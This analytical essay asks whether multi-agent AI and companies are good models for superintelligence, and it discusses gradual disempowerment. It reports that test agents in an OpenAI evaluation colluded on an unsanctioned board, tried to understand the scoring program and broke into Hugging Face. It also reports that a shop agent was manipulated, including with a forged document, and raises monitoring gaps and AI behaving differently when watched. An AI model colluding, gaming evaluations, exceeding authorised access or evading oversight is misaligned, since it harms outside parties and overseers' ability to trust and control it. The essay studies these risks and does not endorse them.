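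To test for causation, the researchers used a puzzle in which a model has to combine numbers to reach a target. For instance, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They found a pattern of internal activity in a small model that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened this pattern, the model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%.

This shows that strengthening the pattern improved accuracy on the puzzle, but not that a debate did. Strengthening other, randomly chosen conversational patterns made accuracy only about 4 points higher than strengthening patterns unrelated to conversation. Suppressing the surprise pattern reduced accuracy only to 23.8%, a small loss if conversation accounted for most of the accuracy. A model that writes "Oh!" or "Wait" may also just be rechecking its sums, as one careful person would, and the strengthened model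 did check its answers far more often. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the gain, but their estimate depends on an AI model's counts and on the assumption that those counts covered every relevant habit.

In a second experiment, they trained small models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems, then rewarded them for correct answers. After 40 steps of the reward stage, one model reached about 38% accuracy if it had started with dialogues and 28% if it had started with monologues, but the same model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up. With another model, the dialogue version still led after 150 steps, at 40% against 18%. Dialogue therefore seems to help small models learn this puzzle, though the dialogues may also have contained more mistakes and corrections to learn from. A better test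 would compare one voice with several while keeping the amount of checking the same.

Kim and colleagues are fairly careful, writing that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning that it may be more than a side effect. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) are less careful in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, where they assert that conversation "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks, although two of them also worked on Kim and colleagues' study. The study's interventions used small models and mostly one arithmetic puzzle, so they cannot support such a broad claim.

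### Agents running a shop

The best-known attempt to let AI run a business is Anthropic's Project Vend, which began in 2025 with a small shop in its San Francisco office. At first a single Claude model set the prices, ordered the stock and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff. The shop lost money over about a month, partly because the model sold metal cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts.

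In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the shopkeeper a chief executive, another Claude agent. According to Anthropic's account of December 2025, the number of discounts then fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents drifted into long conversations about "eternal transcendence".

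The shop began to make money, though Anthropic suspected this was despite the chief executive. Anthropic gave more credit to routine procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before it made an offer. A third agent, which designed and sold merchandise, also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

A human boss often helps because they have different experience and don't share the shopkeeper's eagerness to please. Two agents built on similar models may both give in to the same customer. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, a reporter used a forged board document to get the goods made free. Still, Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the management at around the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Running the same shopkeeper for a few weeks without a chief executive would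 have helped show what the chief executive added.

### How much of Moltbook was autonomous?

Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents but readable by people, opened in January 2026. Within days it claimed 1.5 million agents. Many of them ran on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. Screenshots circulated that showed agents founding a religion and complaining about people, and some readers took them as evidence of a machine society.

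The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned those 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 each. An owner could tell an agent what to post. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a timer, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. To estimate how often owners intervened, the researcher Ning Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give about 1.06.

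Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. By this measure, 15.3% of active agents were autonomous, 54.8% were influenced by people, and the remaining 30% or so were unclear. None of the six viral episodes he traced clearly began with an autonomous agent. The method is rough, because an owner can write a dramatic personality for an agent and then leave it to the timer, so that the timing looks autonomous even though a person supplied the idea.

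Other researchers asked whether the agents affected one another. David Holtz found that more than 93% of comments in the first few days received no reply, and that about a third of messages were exact copies of a few templates. Ming Li and colleagues found that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to the agents they interacted with. If these findings are right, much of Moltbook did not satisfy the coupling claim, the easiest of the four to satisfy.

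Agents can appear to form communities without influencing one another much. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* found that chatbots in an earlier network engaged more with chatbots like themselves, although nobody had told them to. The characters they had been given may be enough to explain this, because a chatbot that plays a football fan will reply to posts about football. These findings make Moltbook a poor example of a future with billions of interacting minds, though Evans and colleagues call it one of the "embryonic glimpses" of that future.

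### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents influenced one another even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, and describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks.

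OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack. The investigators judged that the main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

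The exchange comes to about 58 messages or files per agent, which is strong evidence for the coupling claim. If the investigators are right about the motive, the case also resembles Wiener's machine that wins war games on points, because the agents were working toward a good result on what OpenAI intended as a measure of their ability.

It is less clear whether the group had a goal of its own. If most of the agents ran on the same model, each might have pursued the same aim alone. To tell, investigators would need to compare the group with agents that could not communicate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked about. One incident during a hacking test does not show how often agents would act similarly in ordinary work.

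### Which limits of human groups remain?

AI agents still have to put effort into coordination. In the experiments, agents spent more of their budget communicating with one another as groups grew, much as people spend more time in meetings. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts about 51 turns for a group of five and about three times as many, 157, for a group of ten, though the figure for ten is an extrapolation from smaller groups. Hemmatian and colleagues compare research on people with research on language models and find diminishing returns to group size in both. Agents may one day exchange information in a more compact form than sentences, which would make coordination take less effort.

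Groups of AI agents are also still prone to shared errors, perhaps more so than groups of people. Unlike an employer hiring people, a company can easily run 50 copies of the best model, and the copies will tend to get stuck on the same problems. If the errors of 1,000 copies had a correlation of 0.5, their average would be only about as accurate as the average of two independent estimates. The true correlation depends on the task and on how differently the copies approach it, but the leniency of the shop's chief executive suggests that giving a copy a new job title is not enough to make it approach a task differently.

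Speed is a much weaker limit. In the earlier example of a ten-day job, two days of work could not be divided. If agents worked 50 times as fast as people, one agent would finish the job in just over an hour and a half of working time, and adding more agents could not cut that below about 20 minutes. Amdahl's limit on extra workers would still apply, but the delay would matter to few customers. Steps that need a person's approval would still take as long as before.

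Copying also makes it easier for a group to grow. A firm that needs more staff has to find and train them, whereas an agent can start copies of itself, give each a part of the task and combine the results. Evans and colleagues expect agents to do this repeatedly, forming groups that expand for a hard problem and disappear when it is solved. However, the experiments on coordination give no reason to think that a larger group will always do better work.

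When an experienced employee leaves, a firm loses what that person never wrote down. An agent's records can pass to its replacement in full, including any bad habits in them. But all copies of a model can be withdrawn on the same day, while a firm rarely loses its whole staff at once. After Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, Kim, Gu and colleagues could not run it on the last two of their six sets of tasks. A company that had built its procedures around that model would have had to replace every copy at once.

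## Are companies a good model for superintelligent AI?

No superintelligence exists to study, so several writers have used the record of companies to reason about advanced AI. Companies have existed for centuries, and they are powerful, artificial and hard for any one person to control. Some of these writers find the record reassuring, while others conclude that people should worry about companies rather than AI.

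### When an analogy counts as evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they are also similar in some further way. Such arguments never prove their conclusions, and some are much stronger than others.

Suppose heavy lorries crack the surface of a town's bridge and wake the people who live beside it. A firm now wants to run buses of the same weight over the bridge. Weight causes the cracks, so the town should expect the buses to cause them too. But the lorries wake people because they come at five in the morning, and the buses will start at eight, so the comparison gives no reason to expect the buses to wake anyone.

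A conclusion about one thing carries over to another only if the properties they share produce the result. Even then, a difference between them can cancel the effect. For instance, buses that spread their weight over more axles than lorries may do less damage to the road.

The philosopher Paul Bartha built a theory of analogy around these links between properties and results. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that his criteria depend on ambiguous words such as "essential" and "relevant". That is a problem for a general theory, but in a particular case one can usually ask what caused the result and look for the same cause in the other system. With companies, people often disagree about the cause, such as why Exxon told the public less than its scientists knew.

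Analogies can also suggest ideas, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from justifying them. Someone who compares AI agents to a company's staff may think of auditing them without warning, as Beer's head office audits its bakeries. The audits might work well even if agents are nothing like staff.

### Machines made of people

Norbert Wiener compared organisations with machines in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954), after warning about machines that make decisions. He likened a machine that cannot learn to the paw in "The Monkey's Paw", which carries out requests literally. In that story, a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at a factory. Wiener likened a machine that can learn to the genie in the bottle, which is not obliged to decide as its owner would.

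Wiener then extended the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", by which he meant government offices, large laboratories, armies and corporations. He argued that people become parts of a machine when an organisation uses them as "cogs and levers and rods" instead of as responsible human beings. By this standard, a company is less of a machine if its staff can refuse a bad order.

In *Emergences*, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis (2019) described how companies come to meet that condition. He called corporations hybrids of technology and people, with goals that differ from those of their founders, shareholders, employees and customers. Employees used to be able to ignore a policy that was unkind or made no sense, but they can't make an exception once the company has written the policy into its software. Davies's gate agent could have bent a rule written on paper, but would have no discretion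 if software enforced it.

One of Hillis's weaker arguments is that Ashby's law makes it impossible for individuals to control such complicated entities, because a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls. This is the popular version of the law that Heylighen and Joslyn warn against. An inspector who only wants to keep a factory from poisoning a river doesn't have to match everything the factory can do, because closing the factory stops every kind of leak.

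Hillis also gave the example of conspiracy groups on Facebook, which he thought arose from the company's business model even though nobody there had decided to encourage them. This is plausible, but it would make the groups a side effect rather than a goal. A factory emits smoke whether or not anybody wants it, and would run just as well without it.

When Hillis claimed that corporations could not grow very large before information technology, the roboticist Rodney Brooks mentioned the East India Company. Hillis replied that its parts were less tightly coupled. Brooks later added that the company had drawn on schools that taught people to write and calculate uniformly, so one clerk could replace another anywhere in its operations. If so, companies are machine-like partly because their staff are standardised, which is closer to Wiener's view than to Hillis's.

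### The "slow AI" argument

Two science fiction writers made the comparison famous in December 2017. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) began with one of Musk's examples, an AI whose owners ask it to pick strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technologists found this believable because they already worked for technology companies, which try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors.

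Chiang wrote that the strawberry AI lacks insight, the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour and ask whether they are a good idea. He thought corporations lacked it too. He argued that the people who run them are capable of insight, but that capitalism does not reward them for using it and teaches them to accept whatever the market decides.

Later that month Charles Stross gave a talk in Leipzig, which he published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). He described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844. In 1844, Britain began to let people register a company for a fee; before then, they had needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. He argued that companies replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells, and can even remove a chief executive who harms them.

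Stross compared companies with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because its makers gave it no other aim. He argued that companies, whatever they make, all have the implicit goal of generating revenue, since a company without revenue goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. They usually pursue this goal by selling their product, and sometimes by changing laws or habits so that revenue comes in anyway. The writer Cory Doctorow said on Boing Boing that he was a third person who saw corporations as "slow AIs".

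Chiang and Stross both used Musk as an example of someone who feared AI when he should have feared companies. Nine months later, Musk called companies cybernetic collectives on Rogan's podcast.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted part of the comparison, agreeing that companies and future AIs are both "non-human optimizers". Facebook's employees know that people enjoy friendships away from the screen, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence could similarly understand exactly what people value and have no reason to pursue it.

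This conclusion passes the test for a good analogy because the harm in both cases comes from pursuing a proxy objective, regardless of whether employees or software pursue it. Twitter's ranking by engagement is an example from a company, and the Hugging Face break-in is probably one from AI agents.

But Chiang went further and wrote that fears of superintelligence need not "reflect a real threat". Alexander compared this to noticing that fusion power plants would resemble stars, declaring that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concluding that nobody will ever build one. Several of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang was writing about capitalism and had made no argument about AI. They are right about most of the essay, but Chiang did make one direct argument, that superintelligence is such a vague idea that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician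 absorbed in proofs that no human can follow. One reader replied that a harmless AI in one laboratory would not stop somebody from building a dangerous one in another.

In 2017, Stross saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming soon. He thought engineers were building tools that resemble a human mind about as much as a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull. AI agents have since become much more self-directed. His comparison may still be apt, but it isn't very comforting, because AI could be unlike a human mind and still outperform it, just as a 737 flies faster and carries more than any seagull.

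### Three forms of superintelligence

Whether a company already counts as superintelligent depends on what the word means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to one of the book's chapters, summarises them.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
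- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at tasks that they can divide up and do at the same time.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

AISafety.info, an introductory website, concludes that companies most resemble the collective form of superintelligence. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But they fall short of Bostrom's definition, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives as a system that vastly outperforms every current one across many very general fields. Companies also lack the other two forms, speed and quality superintelligence. No number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover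 general relativity.

Companies have a larger advantage over individuals in designing aircraft than in playing board games. One team can work on the wings while others work on the engines and the electronics, so Boeing can produce a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. If Boeing had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little more than send its strongest player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. It was only one game, and a close one, so the voters must have played much better together than most of them could have alone, but they did not surpass the best individual.

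A company can also ask everybody for an idea and keep the best. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. On average, the best of 10 ideas scores about 65, the best of 100 about 75, the best of 1,000 about 82 and the best of a million about 99. Going from 1,000 people to a million raises the best score only about as much as going from one person to ten.

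Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on people's ideas being independent and, as in Hong and Page's simulation, on somebody being able to recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, partly through a move that a commentator took for a mistake. A committee of experts would probably have voted that move down if one of them had suggested it.

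A better AI model can get past this limit because it raises the average quality of ideas. If ideas averaged 80 instead of 50, a single new idea would typically be as good as the best of about 450 old ones. The performance of companies is therefore good evidence about what many minds of ordinary ability can do together, but not about what a better mind could do.

### Six properties compared

Most arguments that use companies to draw conclusions about AI depend on one or more of six properties. The table compares these properties in companies, the AI systems of late 2026, and the kind of superintelligence that people worry about. The last column is speculation, because nobody knows whether such a system would have all these properties.

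| Property | A company | AI systems in 2026 | A hypothetical superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Does many tasks at once, but each step takes as long as a person needs | Write text and code far faster than people, then often wait for approval | Fast at every step |
| Copying | Has to hire and train | Developers can run thousands of copies, which share the same faults | Copies itself wherever it can find computers |
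| Unity of purpose | Owners, managers and staff disagree | Copies behave alike, though not always | Perhaps one aim for all copies |
| Self-improvement | Changes its procedures, but not its employees' brains | Do much of the work on their successors, under supervision | Redesigns itself |
| Dependence on people | Complete | Need people for chips, power, money and supervision | Small, or none |
| Exposure to law | Courts can fine it and imprison its managers | The companies that run them answer for them | Only as much as somebody can enforce |

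Courts can usually catch up with a company because it changes slowly. The antitrust case against Google has lasted for years, but Google still runs a search engine that a court order can affect. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted within a single week. There may therefore be no time to respond to a system that can act without waiting for people. There will still be time when a company's AI agents need human approval, for as long as the approval is genuine. But at the software company that doubled its output of code, people ended up reviewing a smaller share of the changes.

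Copying weakens the protection that comes from having many companies. Suppose ten competitors each have a 5% chance of making the same disastrous decision. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten make it is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If they all follow the advice of the same AI model, the chance is 5%. Customers can escape a company's bad mistake by switching to a competitor only if some competitor hasn't made the same mistake.

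A company's internal disagreements also protect outsiders. Even if a company is an agent in List and Pettit's sense, some of its employees may object to a plan, delay it or tell a journalist. It would be unwise to count on AI agents to do the same. More than half of the agents in OpenAI's test joined an attack, and it is unclear whether the rest declined or were busy with something else. Copies of a superintelligence might come to disagree as they gained different experiences, but we can't judge how likely that is by looking at companies.

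Companies offer almost no guidance on self-improvement. Hillis described a feedback loop in which companies gather resources, gain power from them and use it to gather more. If the loop were strong, one might expect companies to become less likely to disappear as they aged. That risk hardly changed with age, although age is only a rough guide to power. AI may be different because an AI system can work directly on its own successor. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, though the company has sped up less than this might suggest. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an essay in which Chiang argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design better and better versions of themselves without end, looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. The record of companies can't settle this dispute,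 because no company has been able to redesign the minds that run it. But the finding that the slowest stage of a process limits the whole does carry over from companies to AI for now.

People can restrain a company by refusing to work for it or buy from it. In 1972, Chilean truck owners nearly stopped the country's economy because nobody else could move the goods. Today's AI developers depend just as much on engineers, suppliers and customers, so outsiders can put pressure on them in the same ways. This leverage weakens as machines take over the work, and the argument known as gradual disempowerment starts from this point.

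The law currently regulates AI through the companies that run it. OpenAI had to account for the break-in, and nobody proposed to put its agents on trial. A fine works if whoever pays it can change the system's behaviour. If a superintelligence were beyond its owner's control, the owner could avoid the fine only by not building or releasing it, so the law would have to apply before it was built or released. Lawmakers already do this with some products, such as new medicines, which need approval before a drug company can sell them.

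### Will AI be manageable because companies are?

Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* gives a cheerful version of this inference. It predicts that a world with superintelligent, machine-run corporations would be much like today's, but with cheaper goods and more leisure. It presents governments as a greater concern, because they make their own laws.

In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) argued that governments and corporations had developed goals of their own but still served people, though imperfectly, and that seven billion people could not feed themselves without them. He expected thinking machines to be "like that, only more so". He expected them to be powerful enough to hurt people and did not think they would always act in people's interests.

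At the 2019 meeting, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out to Hillis that people had become healthier and safer, on average, since large corporations and nation states appeared. This is a good answer to the claim that powerful organisations with their own goals must make people worse off, but it is weaker as a forecast about AI, because the causes of the improvement might not last. Companies needed healthy workers and customers with money to spend, and governments made them install guards on machines and stop selling spoiled food. An AI system that needed neither workers nor customers would have less reason to keep people healthy, and governments might not be able to force it to.

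Saying that a superintelligent AI would be like a company, "only more so", is also a large extrapolation. A bridge that has carried 20-tonne lorries for years will probably hold one of 22 tonnes, but its record is not good evidence that it would hold 200 tonnes.

Companies have not always been manageable either. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India. The British government took over its territories only in 1858, about a century after the company began conquering Bengal. Most companies today obey courts because the state that enforces the rulings is much stronger than they are. The history of companies is therefore a reason to preserve governments' ability to restrain AI systems or switch them off, rather than to assume they will always have it.

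Optimists can reply that AI systems are in some ways easier to supervise than companies. Investigators can read every message an agent sent, and can run the same model again in the same situation to see what it does, which nobody can do with a chief executive. A developer can also withdraw a model overnight, whereas a court may need years to change a company.

These are real advantages with today's systems, but they depend on somebody looking. At Anthropic, only a tiny fraction of the transcripts flagged by a program reached a person. The advantages also depend on the system behaving the same way when it knows it is being watched, and people often don't. The inference from companies is thus reasonable for AI systems that still need people at many steps, but we can learn little from it about a superintelligence.

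### Are companies therefore the real danger?

The opposite conclusion is that people should stop worrying about hypothetical machines and deal with the companies that already exist. Hillis said that superintelligent AI might take over some day, but that with corporations "we have a real example now", and they ought to be easier to control. Chiang was much less worried about Google's DeepMind research division than about the fact that hardly anyone could run an online business without Google's services.

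The facts about companies may be correct, but they don't show that AI is a distraction, since companies and AI could both be dangerous. Showing that would require an argument that superintelligence is impossible, harmless or very far off, and the misconduct of companies has no bearing on any of these. Alexander made the point with Hollywood, where many stars warn about global warming and some people have behaved very badly, but the bad behaviour isn't evidence about the climate.

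Chiang's picture of companies is also out of date. He wrote in 2017 that Google, Facebook and Amazon avoided antitrust scrutiny because they did not raise prices for consumers. Google has since lost its antitrust case, so these companies were subject to external control, though it was slow.

The better reply is that companies are building the AI. One of Alexander's readers argued that the most likely builder of a dangerous AI is an amoral company pursuing money, so a society that restrained its companies would also be safer from AI. This argument holds even if a superintelligence would be nothing like a company, because a company that needed revenue might release it before anyone knew whether it was safe.

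Wiener had a similar worry about the governing machines that people imagined in the 1940s. The danger, he wrote, was that some people would use them to increase their control over everyone else. Chiang has moved closer to this position since his essay. The blog post *Ted Chiang* quotes him telling the podcaster Ezra Klein that most fears of technology are really about "how capitalism will use technology against us".

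This causal argument is much stronger than the analogy, but a government in an arms race could also release a dangerous system too early, though it has no shareholders to please. And even a company with excellent motives would still need to know how to make a superintelligence pursue what people want.

Chiang found it ironic that people hope to align AI with human goals when they have failed to align Facebook and Amazon. That failure may be a reason for pessimism about AI, though the two tasks differ. Engineers can train an AI model directly and test it thousands of times before anyone uses it, while a legislature can only change a company's incentives and wait for the results. On the other hand, the people inside a company already understand what other people value, and most of them share those values.

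### A company without employees

A company staffed by AI agents, of the kind Musk has predicted, would lose whatever restraint its human employees provide. Suppose a manager can hide a defect in a product. The company gains $500 million if nobody finds out and loses $1 billion if somebody does. With a 20% chance of discovery, the company's expected gain is 0.8 × $500 million − 0.2 × $1 billion, or $200 million. The manager would get a bonus of perhaps $2 million but face a 20% chance of prison. Many managers would refuse, and some would refuse even without the threat of prison because they did not want to hurt anyone. An AI agent that only maximised the company's expected profit would hide the defect.

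The law could raise the fine until the company expected to lose money. In this example, that would take a loss of more than $2 billion, because 0.8 × $500 million = 0.2 × $2 billion. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so no fine it could pay would be big enough to deter a very large harm. The threat of prison deters managers whatever the company owns, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI agent.

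However, employees don't reliably restrain a company. Managers sometimes take risks that are bad for the company because their own bonus depends on this year's profit, and an AI agent without a bonus would not have that reason. Clerks carry out harmful orders because they fear losing their jobs. Developers train AI models to refuse some harmful requests, so an agent might refuse such an order. A company with well-trained agents could conceivably behave better than one with ordinary staff.

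It is hard to rely on AI agents to refuse harmful plans, for two reasons. A harmful plan in an ordinary company usually has to pass several people with different consciences, while copies of one model are likely to share any gap in their training. A company can also switch to another model if its agents refuse too often, which is much easier than replacing its workforce. Requiring a named person to approve important decisions would restore some of the restraint if that person had time to understand them, but someone approving a thousand decisions a day would mainly be there to take the blame.

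Hillis describes employees who can no longer make an exception because the policy is in the software. Their company is a step towards one run entirely by AI agents, which would fully meet Wiener's condition because nobody inside it would be acting as a responsible human being. A company run this way would resemble a superintelligent AI more closely than any earlier company has, so the record of companies with human staff would be a worse guide to what it might do.

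## Arguments that AI risk lies in the whole system

Companies staffed by AI agents could also do serious harm, whether or not they resemble a superintelligence. Several researchers argue that an economy full of such companies could leave people powerless even if no AI system rebelled. They think the danger comes from how firms, governments and AI systems affect one another.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

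Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the best-known argument of this kind. It has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
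3. If AI does the work instead, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue these more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. For example, a firm that has grown rich without workers can lobby for laws that suit it.
6. People could eventually lose so much influence that they could not get it back, or even secure food and shelter.

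People might not notice at first that they are losing influence, because they could be getting richer. Suppose people receive 90% of an economy's total income of 100, and companies run by AI receive the rest. If total income later grows to 2,000 and people receive 10% of it, their income has more than doubled, from 90 to 200. But if people and companies spend the same fraction of their income on land, people's share of the land falls from 90% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

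The main evidence offered that governments neglect people they don't need comes from "rentier states", which live on oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. This evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Even an oil state needs people to staff its police and army, so there is no example yet of a government that needs almost nobody.

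Other cases suggest that labour matters less than the argument assumes. Slave owners depended completely on the labour of people they treated terribly. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote and their children care about them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire. Still, voting seems to protect people whose work is no longer needed, at least while somebody enforces election results.

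Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening and organise against it, and thinks their reaction to the prospect of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology itself does. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail.

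This is a reasonable objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people become less dependent on employers and more dependent on the government, which no longer needs their taxes. Strikes also lose their force. A truckers' strike like Chile's in 1972 would achieve little if trucks drove themselves. People therefore have more power to resist now than they would later, so the timing of any resistance matters.

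### A disaster that nobody chose

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more specific disaster in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, technology companies sell software that does the work of managers. Firms that use it make deals faster, so their competitors have to use it too. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs no human workers or suppliers.

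People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators can't follow the transactions. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. They all end the same way because competition keeps replacing slower methods with faster ones, no matter who uses them. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

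A process like this recovers from disturbances, which is one test of whether a system has a goal. Critch nevertheless advises against treating it as an agent. This is sensible, because the friends' walk has no aims beyond those of the friends. His argument depends only on a feedback loop that no participant can stop alone, so it doesn't require a strong claim that the process has a goal.

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to keep people checking their AI systems' decisions. If both keep the checks, each earns 10. If only one drops them, it earns 12 and its slower competitor earns 3. If both drop them, neither gains an advantage, both make more mistakes, and each earns 6. Each company earns more by dropping the checks, whether the other keeps them (12 instead of 10) or drops them (6 instead of 3), so both drop them and earn 6 instead of 10.

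The three versions of the story end the same way, but this is weak evidence because one person wrote them all. Outcomes in real industries vary. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because regulators ground unsafe aircraft and passengers avoid airlines that crash. Critch acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. His story depends on customers and regulators failing to notice the damage, or failing to agree on a response, until the damage is irreversible.

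### Would well-aligned AI prevent this?

Many alignment researchers think the companies in Critch's story are simply misaligned. An AI chief executive that served its shareholders would not let them run out of oxygen. It would warn the board long before then, and AI advisers would warn presidents and prime ministers. A few governments control most of the world's wealth and military power, so they could agree on limits and enforce them. On this view, the most useful thing anyone can do is make each AI system serve its owner reliably.

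The usual reply is that honest advice does not remove the incentive. In the example with two companies, an AI adviser that cared only about its own company's earnings would correctly recommend dropping the checks. It might also recommend an agreement to keep them, but the companies would still have to negotiate and enforce one, and competition law might forbid it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that society can gradually stop serving people's interests while each AI system does what its user asked.

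How far a company falls behind by serving people depends on how much doing so slows its growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one reinvests all its profits while the other spends 5% of them on people's welfare and reinvests the rest. If growth rate is proportional to reinvestment, then when the first has grown 1,000-fold, the second has grown 1,000^0.95, or about 708-fold, and is still 71% as large. If the second company instead waits for human approval of its decisions, and this halves its growth rate, it grows only 1,000^0.5, or about 32-fold, and ends up about 3% as large.

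An automated economy might therefore be able to feed and house people at very little cost, but keeping them in charge could be expensive. If so, aligned AI is a good answer to the outcome Critch describes, in which everybody dies, but a weaker answer to the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The software company that doubled its output of code had already let the share of changes reviewed by people fall, although nobody there wanted worse code.

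Risk also depends on whom an AI system serves. A system perfectly aligned with a company's shareholders need not serve anyone else, and one perfectly aligned with a dictator would make the dictator harder to remove. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving ordinary people AI delegates to argue for their interests, taxing revenue from AI, and tracking how much of the economy AI systems control. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because countries without them would grow faster. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan.

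### Courts and auditors for AI agents

Evans and colleagues also look for safety in how a system is organised, but they are much more hopeful. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way for minds to work together, such as language, writing or law. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, rather than from a single enormous mind.

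Developers commonly train a model by having people rate its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and think it cannot work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which agents take on roles with known rules, like those of judge, lawyer and juror in a court, which stay the same no matter who fills them. AI systems would also check one another. For example, a labour department's system could audit a company's hiring program for discrimination.

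Auditors of this kind seem necessary, since people can't read everything that thousands of agents write. But they are more useful when their mistakes differ from those of the systems they audit. Suppose a hiring program's own safeguards miss 10% of unfair decisions. If an auditor independently misses 10% of the decisions the safeguards missed, only 1% of all unfair decisions get through. If the auditor runs on the same model as the hiring program and misses 80% of them, 8% get through. A government that bought its auditor from the company it was auditing might gain little.

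A court also relies on penalties as well as roles. A lawyer who bribes a juror knows she can lose her licence or go to prison. It is unclear what would deter an agent in the same way. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were assigned the role of separate participants in a test, but they abandoned it once they found a way to exchange messages. Evans and colleagues could fairly answer that OpenAI had put more care into building the agents than into building the institution around them.

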